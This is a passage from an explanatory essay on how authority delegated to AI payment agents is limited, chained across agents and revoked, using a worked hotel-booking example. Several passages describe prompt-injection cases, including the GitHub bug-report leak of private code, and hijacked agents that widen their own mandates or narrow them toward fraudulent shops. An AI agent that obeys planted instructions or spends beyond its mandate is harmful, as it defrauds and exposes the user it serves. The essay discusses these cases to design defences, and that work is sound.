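One example in AP2's own documentation has this problem. An agent is to buy two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000 while the user is absent. The price limit is easy to express, but the standard checkout limits can specify only particular shops and item numbers, so the agent would have to list every acceptable seat to express "close to the main stage".

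Companies can define new kinds of limit, such as distance from a landmark. But a shop that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as failed, so a new one is useful only once many shops support it. For now Mira's agent would do better to search first and show her a list of, say, ten rooms. She could approve the list and let the agent book whichever was still available at a good price. This gives the hotel something exact to check, but Mira has to do part of the choosing.

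An agent can obey every limit and still buy the wrong thing, even when the limits are clear. It could book the right hotel for the wrong weekend if the mandate didn't fix the dates, or pay €370 for a room that costs €200 on another site. A hotel could plant text that persuades the agent to choose a non-refundable rate. As with signed web requests, valid signatures don't reveal these mistakes. Racioppi writes that "constraints bound *authority*, not *judgment*". Mira's €800 total limits how much she can lose, but it doesn't make a good trip more likely.

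The law requires more of human agents. Under section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations if the agent knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. A human agent who spent Mira's whole budget on a bad room could therefore breach his duty without exceeding his authority. Racioppi models his signed mandates on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, hoping that lawyers will find them familiar, but concedes that their legal status isn't settled. Even if courts accepted them, the software could enforce only the written limits. A judge would have to apply any wider duty afterwards, to a person or company.

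Another weakness of AP2 is that the agent drafts the mandate that will restrain it. A hijacked agent could ask for a €5,000 limit or add a fraudulent shop to the list. Later checks would not catch this, because they compare the purchase with whatever Mira approved. Her best protection is to read the mandate carefully on the trusted surface before she approves it with her fingerprint.

### Approving each purchase or allowing it in advance

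If Mira approves every booking, she doesn't need to tell the agent what counts as a decent hotel, because she can look at the photographs and decide. OpenAI's Dots take this approach, and it makes sense for a product that millions of people are trying for the first time. But waiting for approval slows the agent down. Concert tickets can sell out in minutes, and a cheap fare may disappear while Mira is asleep.

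People who see many approval requests may stop reading them. South and colleagues warn of this "prompt fatigue" but did not measure it. The best evidence comes from older research on phones and browsers. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) studied the screens that used to list an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of those in the online survey could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

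People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. They continued past at most a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in either browser. The browsers had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap between them, but the figures suggest that people can pay attention when a warning looks serious and isn't usually a false alarm.

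A purchase differs from both cases, because Mira asked for it and is spending her own money. She may well read a €370 hotel booking more carefully than a list of app permissions, but she is less likely to study the thirtieth grocery order of the year. Spending limits are therefore still needed when a person approves each payment. Without a limit, one careless approval could send €3,000 to a thief, while an agent that never asked for approval but had an €800 limit could lose at most €800.

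Approval also has to cover the payment that goes through. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a company can approve an invoice and then pay the wrong account because someone changed the account number afterwards. In their system, a person approves a hash of the amount, the payee, the account and other details, so a later change to any of them cancels the approval.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that the requests an agent signs carry one marker for actions within the agent's mandate and another for actions that a human specifically approved. A hotel could ask for the second marker before accepting an expensive non-refundable booking. Ganesan designed the system mainly for agents that write software and has not yet built a full version.

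Most of these designs combine the two approaches. Racioppi lets the principal mark each type of action as automatic, requiring confirmation or forbidden. Blackburn and colleagues let an agent make routine payments alone but require approval for a new payee, a changed account, a larger amount or an irreversible payment. They argue that confirming every payment would defeat the purpose of delegating.

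These triggers suit a company that pays the same suppliers every month. They would work badly for Mira because the airline and hotel are new payees, so she would have to approve every payment. For a holiday, it might be better for the agent to ask her only when a booking is non-refundable, when the dates differ from her calendar or when the price is well above that of similar rooms. The comparison prices should come from a reliable source other than the agent.

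Nobody has yet shown where the line should be. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they give up, but neither figure would show whether they had read what they approved. A better experiment would mix a few wrong bookings in with the right ones and count how many people noticed them.

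## Authority passed from one agent to another

Mira's agent hands the flight booking to one company's agent and the room booking to another's, and either of those could hand part of the job to another agent. The hotel in Lisbon then has to check more than a single mandate, including whether each agent had permission to involve the next and whether Mira's limits still applied at every step.

### Sub-agents in law

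The law presumes that a human agent may not delegate, because a principal usually picks an agent for that person's skill or honesty. Under section 3.15 of the American Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. The principal can give that permission expressly. It can also be implied, because the American Law Institute defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

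Section 2349 of California's Civil Code lists the cases in which an agent has implied authority to delegate. Unless the principal forbids it, an agent can delegate purely mechanical acts, acts that the agent can't perform but the subagent lawfully can, and acts that people in that place customarily delegate. A human travel agent who used a specialist to issue airline tickets could probably rely on custom.

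Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the first agent does, and the first agent isn't responsible to third persons for the subagent's acts. A hotel with an unpaid bill would therefore seek payment from the principal. The principal could then make a claim against the first agent, who under the Restatement is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the first agent wasn't allowed to delegate, the subagent works for the first agent alone under section 2350.

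Italian law is less strict with the first agent. Under article 1717 of the Italian Civil Code, an agent who appoints a substitute without permission is liable for what the substitute does, unless the job made a substitute necessary. If the principal allowed a substitute without naming one, the agent is liable only for choosing carelessly and for the instructions they gave the substitute. The principal can also sue the substitute directly. Racioppi compares his chains of signed mandates to this kind of substitution.

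If the hotel agent booked the wrong weekend, Mira could hold her own provider responsible under the American rule. Under the Italian rule, her provider would owe her nothing if it had her permission to delegate, chose a reputable company and passed on the right dates. She would have to pursue that company instead. Either rule could bind only the companies behind the agents, not the software.

Software designs differ in how they handle permission to delegate. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, is the strictest. It allows a sub-agent to exist only after the human principal has signed its certificate and spending policy. *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types before one can delegate to the other. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) limits the number of handovers, to three by default. This default reverses the legal presumption against delegation, since a principal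 who says nothing about delegation has allowed three handovers.

### Asking a server for a new token

One way to pass authority on is to have a server issue a new access token at each step. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard, sets out how this works. For Mira's hotel booking, it would go as follows:

1. The hotel agent sends the server one token that represents Mira and another that represents itself.
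2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its own policy permits the exchange. Mira's token can list who may act for her.
3. The server issues a new token with Mira as the subject and the hotel agent as the current actor. The new token can carry narrower permissions and expire quickly. In one of the standard's examples it lasts a minute.

If the hotel agent sends only Mira's token, the result is impersonation. The new token makes the agent indistinguishable from Mira, so the hotel may never find out that an agent was involved.

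When a token has passed through several agents, the server can record the earlier ones inside it, with the oldest in the innermost layer. This record can help an investigator trace what happened, but the standard makes earlier actors "informational only". When the hotel decides whether to accept a booking, it may consider only the token's main contents and the current actor, so it is not supposed to refuse the booking because the record includes a company it distrusts.

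This works if the hotel trusts the server to have narrowed Mira's authority correctly. But the hotel can't confirm that from the token, and every handover needs a live connection to the server. Prakash notes that when the agents belong to different companies, those companies also need an arrangement for their servers to recognise each other's tokens.

The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026) would make the list of actors more useful by setting common rules for extending and validating it from one exchange to the next. The rules also cover versions of the list that disclose only some of the actors.

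### Credentials that a holder can narrow

The other approach lets an agent narrow a credential itself, without contacting a server. Its best-known early form is the macaroon, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses a keyed hash, H(k, m), which is a short code that a computer calculates from a secret key k and a message m. Suppose a travel service with the key k issues a macaroon for Mira's trip, and her agent adds two restrictions:

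t₀ = H(k, "Mira's trip")

t₁ = H(t₀, "hotels only")

t₂ = H(t₁, "at most €370")

Her agent gives the hotel agent the three pieces of text and the last code, t₂. The hotel agent can add another restriction by calculating t₃ from t₂. It can't remove the €370 limit, because it would need t₁, and there is no practical way to calculate t₁ from t₂. To check the macaroon, the travel service starts from k, recalculates every code and tests the request against every restriction.

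Anyone who checks a macaroon needs k, which also lets them create new ones. That is harmless when a service checks its own macaroons, but Mira wouldn't want every hotel in Lisbon to have the key. Newer designs replace the keyed hash with digital signatures. Each holder signs the next link with its own secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with public keys. Prakash's protocol works this way, using an existing token format called Biscuit.

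With signatures, the checker has to confirm that each link is narrower than the one before. Racioppi gives a precise rule for this. In the table, Σ, Γ and V describe one mandate, and Σ′, Γ′ and V′ describe the mandate that its holder passes on.

| Part of the mandate | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Σ′ ⊆ Σ | Mira allows flights and hotels, and the hotel agent gets only hotels |
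| Conditions | Γ′ ⊇ Γ | The hotel agent keeps every condition Mira set and may receive more |
| Period | V′ ⊆ V | The hotel agent gets 24 of Mira's 48 hours |
| Human confirmation | It can't weaken | If Mira must confirm a non-refundable room, the hotel agent must ask her too |

The sign for conditions points the other way because each extra condition reduces what the agent can do.

Designs differ over what to do when an agent asks for more authority than its parent has. *AGENTCAP* treats the request as invalid, and *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that create other agents, also refuses it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead reduces the new agent's scope to what its role and its parent's scope have in common. Reducing the scope lets the work continue, but the new agent may start a job that it can't finish. Refusing seems better for payments, since an attempt to widen authority may be the first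 sign that someone has hijacked an agent.

### Checking every link

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a draft from September, gives a full procedure for checking a chain. The hotel would refuse the booking as soon as one of these tests failed:

1. Every link has a valid signature, and the first comes from a key that the hotel trusts.
2. Every link after the first contains a hash of the link before it.
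3. The links are in order, and the chain is no longer than the first link allows.
4. No link permits more than the one before it, or leaves out one of its limits.
5. No link has expired, and none lasts longer than the one before it.
6. The agent making the request shows that it holds the secret key matching the last link.
7. Nobody has revoked any of the links.
8. The request is within the limits of the last link.

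The hotel can do all this without contacting Mira, her provider or the server that issued the first link, but it needs a reasonably recent list of revoked links. *AGENTCAP* repeats the checks for every request because a link that was valid an hour ago may no longer be valid.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a problem that the hash in the second test is meant to prevent. Suppose Mira's agent holds one mandate for her holiday and another for a work trip, and both allow hotels. It gives the hotel agent a link under the holiday mandate. Without the hash, someone could present the same link under the work mandate, all the other tests might pass, and her employer could end up paying for her holiday.

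A chain can also pass every test when an agent in the middle has been hijacked. As Niyikiza points out, that agent can narrow authority in a way that suits the attacker. If planted text took over Mira's agent, for example, the agent could restrict the hotel agent to a single fraudulent hotel. That restriction would be valid, because one hotel is less than Mira allowed.

### What the checks cost

Checking a chain takes very little computing time. Prakash measured 0.19 milliseconds for a credential that nobody had passed on and 0.75 milliseconds after five handovers. In ten runs where one AI agent delegated a task to another, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%, to an average run time of 2.7 seconds. The language models took up nearly all the rest. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a design that stores delegations as signed public messages, needed about 0.015 milliseconds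 per link. These figures cover only the calculation. Fetching the links or an up-to-date list of revocations takes longer.

Prakash also ran 600 attacks, and his protocol rejected all of them. These were six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times. The repeats add little evidence, because software that follows fixed rules should give the same answer every time. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They failed to stop authority from being handed over more times than permitted, which is a real weakness. They also accepted a handover that gave no reason for delegating, but that matters only because Prakash's protocol requires a reason. None of the attacks had several agents jointly overspend a budget, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent that.

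Neither test involved real customers, so the results can't show how often chains would fail in use. They do suggest that the checks are fast enough for a hotel to run.

### A blank link in the middle

*NostrAgent* checks seven things at each link, including whether the lists of allowed resources and actions are subsets of those in the previous link. It also lets a principal leave either list blank to mean "no restriction". Larsen and Moghaddam included this option because a principal who creates the first link often can't yet list every resource the agent will need.

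In the middle of a chain, however, a blank list can erase an earlier restriction. Suppose Mira allows only two hotels, the Tejo and the Alfama:

| Link | Hotels listed | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Mira to her agent | Tejo, Alfama | Valid first link |
| Her agent to the hotel agent | None | Passes |
| The hotel agent to a booking agent | Palácio | Passes |

The second link passes because its list of hotels is empty, and an empty set is a subset of every set. But the system treats an empty list as permission to use any hotel, so the third link can name the Palácio. The third link passes because each check compares a link only with its immediate parent, and the second link doesn't restrict which hotels can be used.

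Larsen and Moghaddam disclose this weakness and recommend restricting every link where it matters. Their system already requires a third list, of capabilities, to be filled in at every link. For the other two lists, the safeguard depends on every agent in the chain filling them in, and an attacker who hijacked an agent would have good reason to leave one blank.

Asor has a better solution, in which the checker refuses any chain where a limit in one link is missing from the next. The first link can still leave something unrestricted, but once any agent has set a limit, no later agent can drop it. Macaroons instead avoid the problem by having the checker test the request against every restriction that anyone has added.

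### Two limits of €500

Even if no link drops a limit, the agents together can spend more than the user authorized. Suppose Mira's agent gives the flight agent a €500 limit and the hotel agent another €500. Each limit is below her €800 total, so both chains are valid, but together the two agents can spend €1,000. Ten agents with the same limit could spend €5,000.

The attenuation rule compares each new limit with the parent's budget. If the budget is B and the agents receive limits L₁ to Lₙ, the rule requires:

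Lᵢ ≤ B for each agent

What Mira needs is:

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ B

A hotel can't check the second condition because it sees only the chain that leads to its own booking, not what the airline has accepted. Asor's format doesn't limit how many agents can receive authority from the same parent. In Prakash's protocol, the budget in a credential limits spending under that credential only, and other software has to add up the spending across credentials.

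One fix is to move the budget instead of copying it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deducts each amount from the parent's balance when it goes to another agent. If Mira's agent gives €430 to the flight agent, it has €370 left and can't give the hotel agent €500. *L3M* similarly limits each loan to what the parent has left, and returns the loan to the parent when the borrowing agent finishes.

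Another fix is to have all the agents draw on a shared balance. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) propose that each agent reserve money from that balance before paying. Mira's wallet could likewise reserve money for two payments at once.

A divided budget has the same drawback as separate mandates for the flight and the room, since one agent can't use what the other saves until somebody moves it. A shared balance avoids this, but every agent has to be able to reach it. Zhu and Wang prove that every design has one of these two drawbacks. Suppose €370 remains, neither agent owns it yet, and the connection between them fails. The flight agent can't tell whether the hotel agent has already spent the money. If the rules let each of them spend it, both might. The money must therefore belong to one of them beforehand, or stay unspent until they can communicate again.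 For Mira, a shared balance is probably better, since her agents need a connection to book anything.

Even with a divided budget, agents can overspend if money returns to the parent too soon. For example, the hotel agent might send a €370 payment and get no reply. Mira's agent assumes the payment failed, takes back the €370 and gives it to a second hotel agent, which books another room. Then the first payment goes through. With a €430 flight, the trip costs €1,170, although every allocation was within the budget when Mira's agent made it.

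Like Blackburn and colleagues, Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping the money reserved until the system confirms what happened. If it never does, nobody can spend that part of the budget again. Mira might then have to approve more money for a second room, which is inconvenient but better than paying for two rooms by accident. The method kept spending within the budget in tests with crashes, lost connections and repeated messages. It works only if every payment goes through software that enforces it, which is hard to arrange when the agents belong to different companies.

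Overspending already happens. Zhu and Wang cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems, though they don't say how many came from delegation.

### The confused deputy

An agent can cause harm when its principal gives it too much authority, and also when it uses its own wide authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, called the second case the confused deputy in 1988. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told it to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

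Suppose the hotel agent serves thousands of customers and has one credential that lets it cancel any of their bookings. A stranger's agent gives it Mira's booking number and asks it to cancel her room. If the hotel agent uses its own credential, the hotel will see a valid request from a company it trusts and cancel the room, even though the stranger had no authority over the booking and forged nothing.

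Niyikiza proposes that the agent act only under a credential that comes with the request. The stranger would have to supply a credential chain that covered Mira's booking, and none exists. This also limits the effect of malicious instructions planted in text the agent reads, because the agent still has only the authority for its current task.

Ganesan describes a 2025 case involving GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Somebody planted instructions in a public bug report, and an agent that read them copied material from private projects into public view. The agent had a single token that gave access to every project its user could reach. A token limited to the public project would have prevented the leak.

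Narrow credentials don't solve the problem completely. If a credential covers two bookings, an attacker may still trick the agent into cancelling the wrong one.

A restriction can also be lost when one system translates it for another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general permission to send email. The mail service checks that permission correctly but would still deliver the summary to Bob, because it never received the restriction. The same could happen if Mira's agent had to translate her mandate into a plain permission to book so that an older hotel system could process it. If the hotel's system receives a limit it can't interpret, Asor and Niyikiza require it to refuse the request, as does AP2.

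### What a correspondent bank knows

Banks also pass authority along chains. A small bank with no access to the American payment system can open an account at a large bank that has it. The large bank, known as the correspondent, then makes dollar payments for the small bank's customers. It knows the small bank but has usually never dealt with those customers.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, expects a correspondent bank to investigate the business, supervision and controls of the bank it serves. Its 2016 guidance on correspondent banking doesn't require the correspondent to run know-your-customer checks on that bank's customers. The correspondent monitors the payments and asks for more information when one looks suspicious.

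A hotel that relies on token exchange trusts the server and ignores the earlier actors. With an attenuated chain, the hotel can check every handover itself. But the signatures show only which keys passed on which permissions, not whether a company in the middle checked who its own customers were.

Checking each link in a chain of authority can miss lies about who the customer is. In 2022 Danske Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about the customers and money-laundering controls of its Estonian branch, which had sent about $160 billion through those banks for customers who lived outside Estonia. The American banks had relied on these false assurances. Checking authority at each link would not have exposed the deception, because the branch may well have had its customers' permission for every payment.

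Correspondent banks often respond to this kind of risk by closing the accounts of entire banks, which cuts off honest customers along with the criminals. A hotel that can't assess an unfamiliar company in the middle of a delegation chain may similarly turn away everyone whose booking comes through that company.

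## Withdrawing an agent's authority

Before the hotel in Lisbon accepts a booking, it should check that nobody has revoked a link in the delegation chain. That check works only if the hotel has received notice of the revocation. Suppose Mira's agent has spent €300 on a flight when she sees it comparing concert tickets in Madrid and presses "stop". Until the companies that handle its payments find out, the agent may be able to spend the remaining €500.

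### How authority ends in law

Authority often ends on a set date or when the job is done. Under the American Law Institute's rules, either the principal or a human agent can also end the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. This takes effect when the other side has notice of it. The main exception is a power given as security, such as a borrower's permission for a lender to sell collateral. The borrower can't usually withdraw this power, because it exists to protect the lender.

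The principal's death also ends the authority, but only once the human agent has notice of it. The principal's loss of mental capacity ends it only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has confirmed it, but a written power of attorney can provide that the authority survives incapacity. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want the action. For example, a human travel agent who learned that Mira was in hospital would probably stop booking.

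Software handles these events badly. If Mira died, her agent's credentials would still pass every check, and the agent might go on booking until somebody stopped it. Only an expiry date ends the agent's authority without anyone having to act, so a mandate needs one even if the principal can revoke it.

A principal who revokes a human agent's authority can still be liable for what the agent does next, because under section 3.11 of the Restatement apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Williston explains in *The Law of Contracts* that telling the agent ends the agency between the two of them but doesn't by itself free the principal from liability to outsiders.

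A principal who withdraws an agent's authority without telling an outsider may still be bound by what the agent does, because the principal led the outsider to believe in that authority and can correct the belief more easily than the outsider can discover the change. Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, part of a collection of principles for international trade, bases this rule on good faith and on a ban on inconsistent behaviour. If Mira told the hotel that a human assistant handled her bookings and then dismissed him without telling the hotel, she might have to pay for a room he booked the following week.

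A signed mandate could change what a hotel can reasonably believe. If the mandate gives an address for checking revocation and the hotel doesn't check, the hotel would struggle to argue that it reasonably thought the mandate was still in force. Mira would have a weaker case if the status service was down or still listed the mandate as valid.

### Stopping a recurring payment

Under a federal rule, Regulation E, American bank customers can stop recurring electronic payments, such as gym membership fees. According to eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*, the customer must tell the bank at least three business days before the payment is due. A phone call is enough, but the bank may require written confirmation within 14 days, and the stop-payment order lapses if the customer doesn't send it. Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations sets the same deadline for cancelling a transfer abroad that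 the customer scheduled in advance.

A customer can also withdraw the payee's permission altogether. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, the official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator, says the bank must then block all future payments of that debit, without waiting for the payee to stop charging. The bank may ask for a copy of the revocation that the customer sent to the payee, and may let later payments through if the copy doesn't arrive within 14 days.

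The most useful feature of this rule is that the customer can go straight to the bank. If somebody has hijacked Mira's agent, she shouldn't have to rely on the agent, or even on its provider, to stop the payments. But the notice period suits a monthly bill much better than an agent that can buy something every minute. The rule also covers only payments that recur at regular intervals, so it wouldn't help with a series of different purchases. (In the EU, a customer can stop a direct debit until the end of the business day before it is due.)

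### Four ways to spread the news

With **short expiry**, the issuer gives the agent an access token that lasts only a short time and refuses to renew it once the agent's authority is revoked. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives a default token lifetime of one hour for the company's workplace services. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

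Each time an agent presents a token, the hotel asks the issuer whether it is still valid. This **status check** is the quickest way to withdraw authority, but the issuer has to answer a query for every use and learns where Mira's agent is shopping.

**Published status lists.** *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a standard that was awaiting publication in November 2026. The issuer gives each token a numbered place in a long row of bits, where a 0 can mean that the token is valid and a 1 that it isn't. The issuer signs and publishes the row, and the hotel downloads all of it and looks up the place it needs. A million tokens take up a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, before compression. Because the hotel downloads everyone's status at once, the issuer can't tell whose token the hotel is checking. However, the hotel could record Mira's place and keep looking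 it up long after her stay.

With **pushed signals**, the issuer tells the hotel when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops sign-in standards, approved the final version of its Shared Signals Framework for this purpose in September 2025. The *Shared Signals Framework* (2025) allows signals about "human or robotic principals", so an agent could be the subject of one. But companies still lack a final common profile to make their systems work together. The working group decided in September 2026 to revise its draft and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

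| Method | Delay | Load | If the service is unreachable | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Up to the rest of the token's life | The issuer keeps renewing every token | The agent stops when its token runs out | The issuer sees when the agent is active |
| Check at each use | Almost none | One question per use | The hotel must refuse everyone or accept unchecked tokens | The issuer sees where the agent uses its token |
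| Published list | Until the hotel fetches an updated list | One download covers many tokens | The hotel can use its saved copy until that expires | The issuer sees who fetched the list, but not whose token they checked |
| Pushed signal | Usually short, but up to 15 minutes at Microsoft | Messages only when something changes, but a connection to every recipient | The hotel hears nothing and keeps accepting the token | Recipients learn about changes to the customer's account |

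The main weakness of pushed signals is that a receiver can't tell an undelivered revocation from no revocation. The OpenID Foundation's *Make event queueing explicit* (2025) explains that when somebody pauses a stream of signals, the sender still adds new events to a queue but doesn't deliver them. A hotel relying on that stream wouldn't know about a revocation waiting in the queue.

Even so, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours when an application can receive signals, on the grounds that a signal can end access sooner. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. That caution is right for payments, because if a signal were lost, an agent could keep spending for more than a day, whereas a short-lived token would expire sooner and limit the losses.

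For Mira, the best place to enforce a revocation is the wallet that pays for everything. If the wallet checks its own record before each payment, it can refuse the next one immediately, without notifying every hotel and airline. But a hotel that lets guests pay on arrival would still need to know about the revocation.

### What happened to web certificates

Websites have had a similar problem for decades. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, and a browser should reject it if the issuer has revoked it. Looker and colleagues describe how each way of checking for revocation created a new problem. Lists of revoked certificates didn't scale well. Browsers could instead check one certificate at a time, but this revealed which website a person was visiting. Websites then began fetching their certificate's status and passing it to the browser, which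 protected privacy but made the status less current.

Most browsers also accepted a certificate if the status service didn't reply, because otherwise a fault at one issuer could have made thousands of websites unreachable. But an attacker who could intercept a connection could often block the reply too, so the check was least reliable during an attack.

The web has since moved towards better revocation lists and shorter certificate lifetimes. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate issuer, closed its service for checking the status of individual certificates in August 2025, and Firefox now downloads a compressed set of revoked certificates. In March 2026 the maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200, and the industry has scheduled a cut to 47 days in 2029.

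Even 47 days would be far too long for an agent that can spend €800 in an afternoon. But a hotel can be stricter than a browser. If it can't check the agent's status, it can hold the room for a few minutes and ask Mira to approve the booking herself.

### How much an agent can spend before it stops

A simple formula limits the loss after Mira decides to revoke:

loss ≤ min(B, r × d)

Here B is the unspent budget, r is the most the agent can spend per minute, and d is the number of minutes until the revocation takes effect everywhere. With €500 left and a rate of €50 a minute, the results are:

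| Delay | Rate × delay | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | €250 | €250 |
| 15 minutes | €750 | €500 |
| 60 minutes | €3,000 | €500 |

Mira's agent could spend its whole budget in ten minutes, so cutting the revocation delay from an hour to 15 minutes saves her nothing, while cutting it from 15 minutes to five saves her €250. If a company's agent had a €100,000 budget and spent at the same rate, the company would have €750 at risk over 15 minutes, but €84,000 over the 28 hours that some of Microsoft's tokens last.

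The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The budget holds across all the agents that share it, even when they pay at the same time.
- The spending rate is a real maximum, not an average.
- The delay runs from Mira's decision until the last place that could accept a payment enforces it. Money the agent spent before she noticed the problem doesn't count.
- No payment that the agent has already sent goes through after the delay ends.
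- The only harm is the money spent. The formula leaves out cancellation fees and private information that the agent has given away.

The assumption about the rate is the hardest to satisfy. An agent that normally spends €50 a minute can make a €500 payment in a second, unless the wallet prevents it. A limit of €50 a minute would work for a business that makes many small payments, but it would stop Mira from booking a €370 room. She would be better off with a small budget and a rule that the wallet asks her before any large payment.

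### Revoking a whole chain

If Mira revokes her agent's authority, the flight and hotel agents should lose the authority they received from it. In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, she publishes a new version of the first delegation marked "revoked". Anyone who later checks a chain that starts with that delegation will find the mark and refuse the request. In their tests, the update typically took 337 milliseconds to appear on all three servers that store the delegations. But those servers ran on a local test network, and they don't synchronise with one another. If one of them missed the update, a hotel that consulted only that server would still accept the agent.

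Another approach makes authority lapse unless it is regularly renewed. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat-bound" credentials, which stay valid only while a parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. If Mira's agent had to send a proof every minute, shutting it down would soon disable the agents below it, even if nobody could contact them. But a broken connection would have the same effect, so a brief network fault could stop a legitimate booking.

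### An agent with several principals

Suppose Mira and her employer use the same hotel agent, and Mira withdraws her permission. If the system shuts down the hotel agent and everything below it, the employer's bookings stop too. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) call this over-revocation in *VERA*. The opposite mistake, under-revocation, is when a system cuts off only the agents in one company's records and misses an agent at another company whose authority also came from Mira.

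Their solution is to remove only the agents that no longer have any valid chain leading back to a principal. If G is the network of delegations, e is the one that Mira withdraws, and reach(G) is the set of agents with a valid chain, the agents to cut off are:

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except for". The hotel agent stays because it still has a chain from the employer. *VERA*'s tests replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. More than half of the combinations included an agent with several sources of authority. In all 320 cases where cutting the whole branch would have stopped a shared agent unnecessarily, the rule kept the agent running. These cases include repeated runs of the same workflows, so they don't represent 320 different situations.

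If Mira and the employer withdraw at the same time and the system processes each withdrawal separately, it will find the other principal's permission still in place both times. The hotel agent could then keep working with no principal. To prevent this, the system has to consider both withdrawals together.

The rule also applies only when any one principal's permission is enough. If a company requires two directors to authorise payments jointly, the agent should stop as soon as either of them withdraws permission.

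Keeping a shared agent running also creates the risk that it will finish Mira's cancelled booking using her employer's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes letting a task continue only if the system explicitly reassigns it to a principal whose authority covers it. The employer's permission to book business trips would not cover Mira's holiday.

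### Payments already under way

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the transactions it has already started. Suppose the hotel agent has reserved a room and put a payment request in the hotel's queue. Even if Mira then presses "stop", her provider confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the token and the agent's program shuts down, the hotel's computer can still process the request and charge her.

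Zhu and Wang's method first stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old mandate. Each company that could complete an action then blocks requests that depend on that mandate, and the system accounts for every message still in transit. In their simulated tests, a delayed action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source, but not when the receiving service also blocked it. If a company doesn't report what happened, the system records the result as unknown instead of assuming the revocation worked.

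Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning a program that lets requests through or blocks them, enforces it and confirms this.
6. Independent records show that no forbidden action took effect during a set period.

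To show why the last two stages matter, the researchers set up eight gateways behind two receivers. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. Of 225 attempted actions, 112 took effect, although the sender's records showed successful delivery. No actions took effect when the connection worked. These numbers don't measure how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers chose which gateways to disconnect and how many requests each would receive.

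They also tested a real AI agent on ten tasks involving files and databases. With the connection blocked, the agent made 344 requests after the revocation, which led to 145 changes. With the connection working, the gateways refused all 31 of its later requests. A wallet that displays "revoked" as soon as it has sent the message could therefore falsely reassure Mira. It should say "stopping" until the companies involved confirm that they have blocked the agent.

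Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking authority after a request has timed out prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Revocation also can't recall information the agent has already sent, such as Mira's passport number.

### Getting the money back

Once a payment is complete, Mira needs a refund or some other remedy, and her chances depend heavily on how the agent paid.

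| Payment method | Before completion | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The shop can often release a hold before it collects the money | The shop can refund the payment, or the cardholder can dispute it through the bank |
| Instant bank transfer | The transfer takes seconds, so there is almost no time to stop it | The bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree |
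| Stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency) | The sender usually can't cancel once the network has accepted the transfer | The recipient can send the money back; some issuers can freeze tokens but rarely do so for an ordinary dispute |

Even quick revocation may come too late to stop a fast payment. Larsen and Moghaddam also tested a small bitcoin payment over the Lightning network, a system for fast transfers. The whole exchange took 157 milliseconds, less than half the time their revocation took to reach all three servers. An agent could therefore use cards for hotels and flights, and reserve instant transfers and stablecoins for amounts Mira can afford to lose.

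Getting the money back doesn't always cancel the purchase. If the hotel had no reason to know about the revocation, it may still have a claim against Mira for a non-refundable room, even after her bank reverses the card payment.

### Who else may revoke

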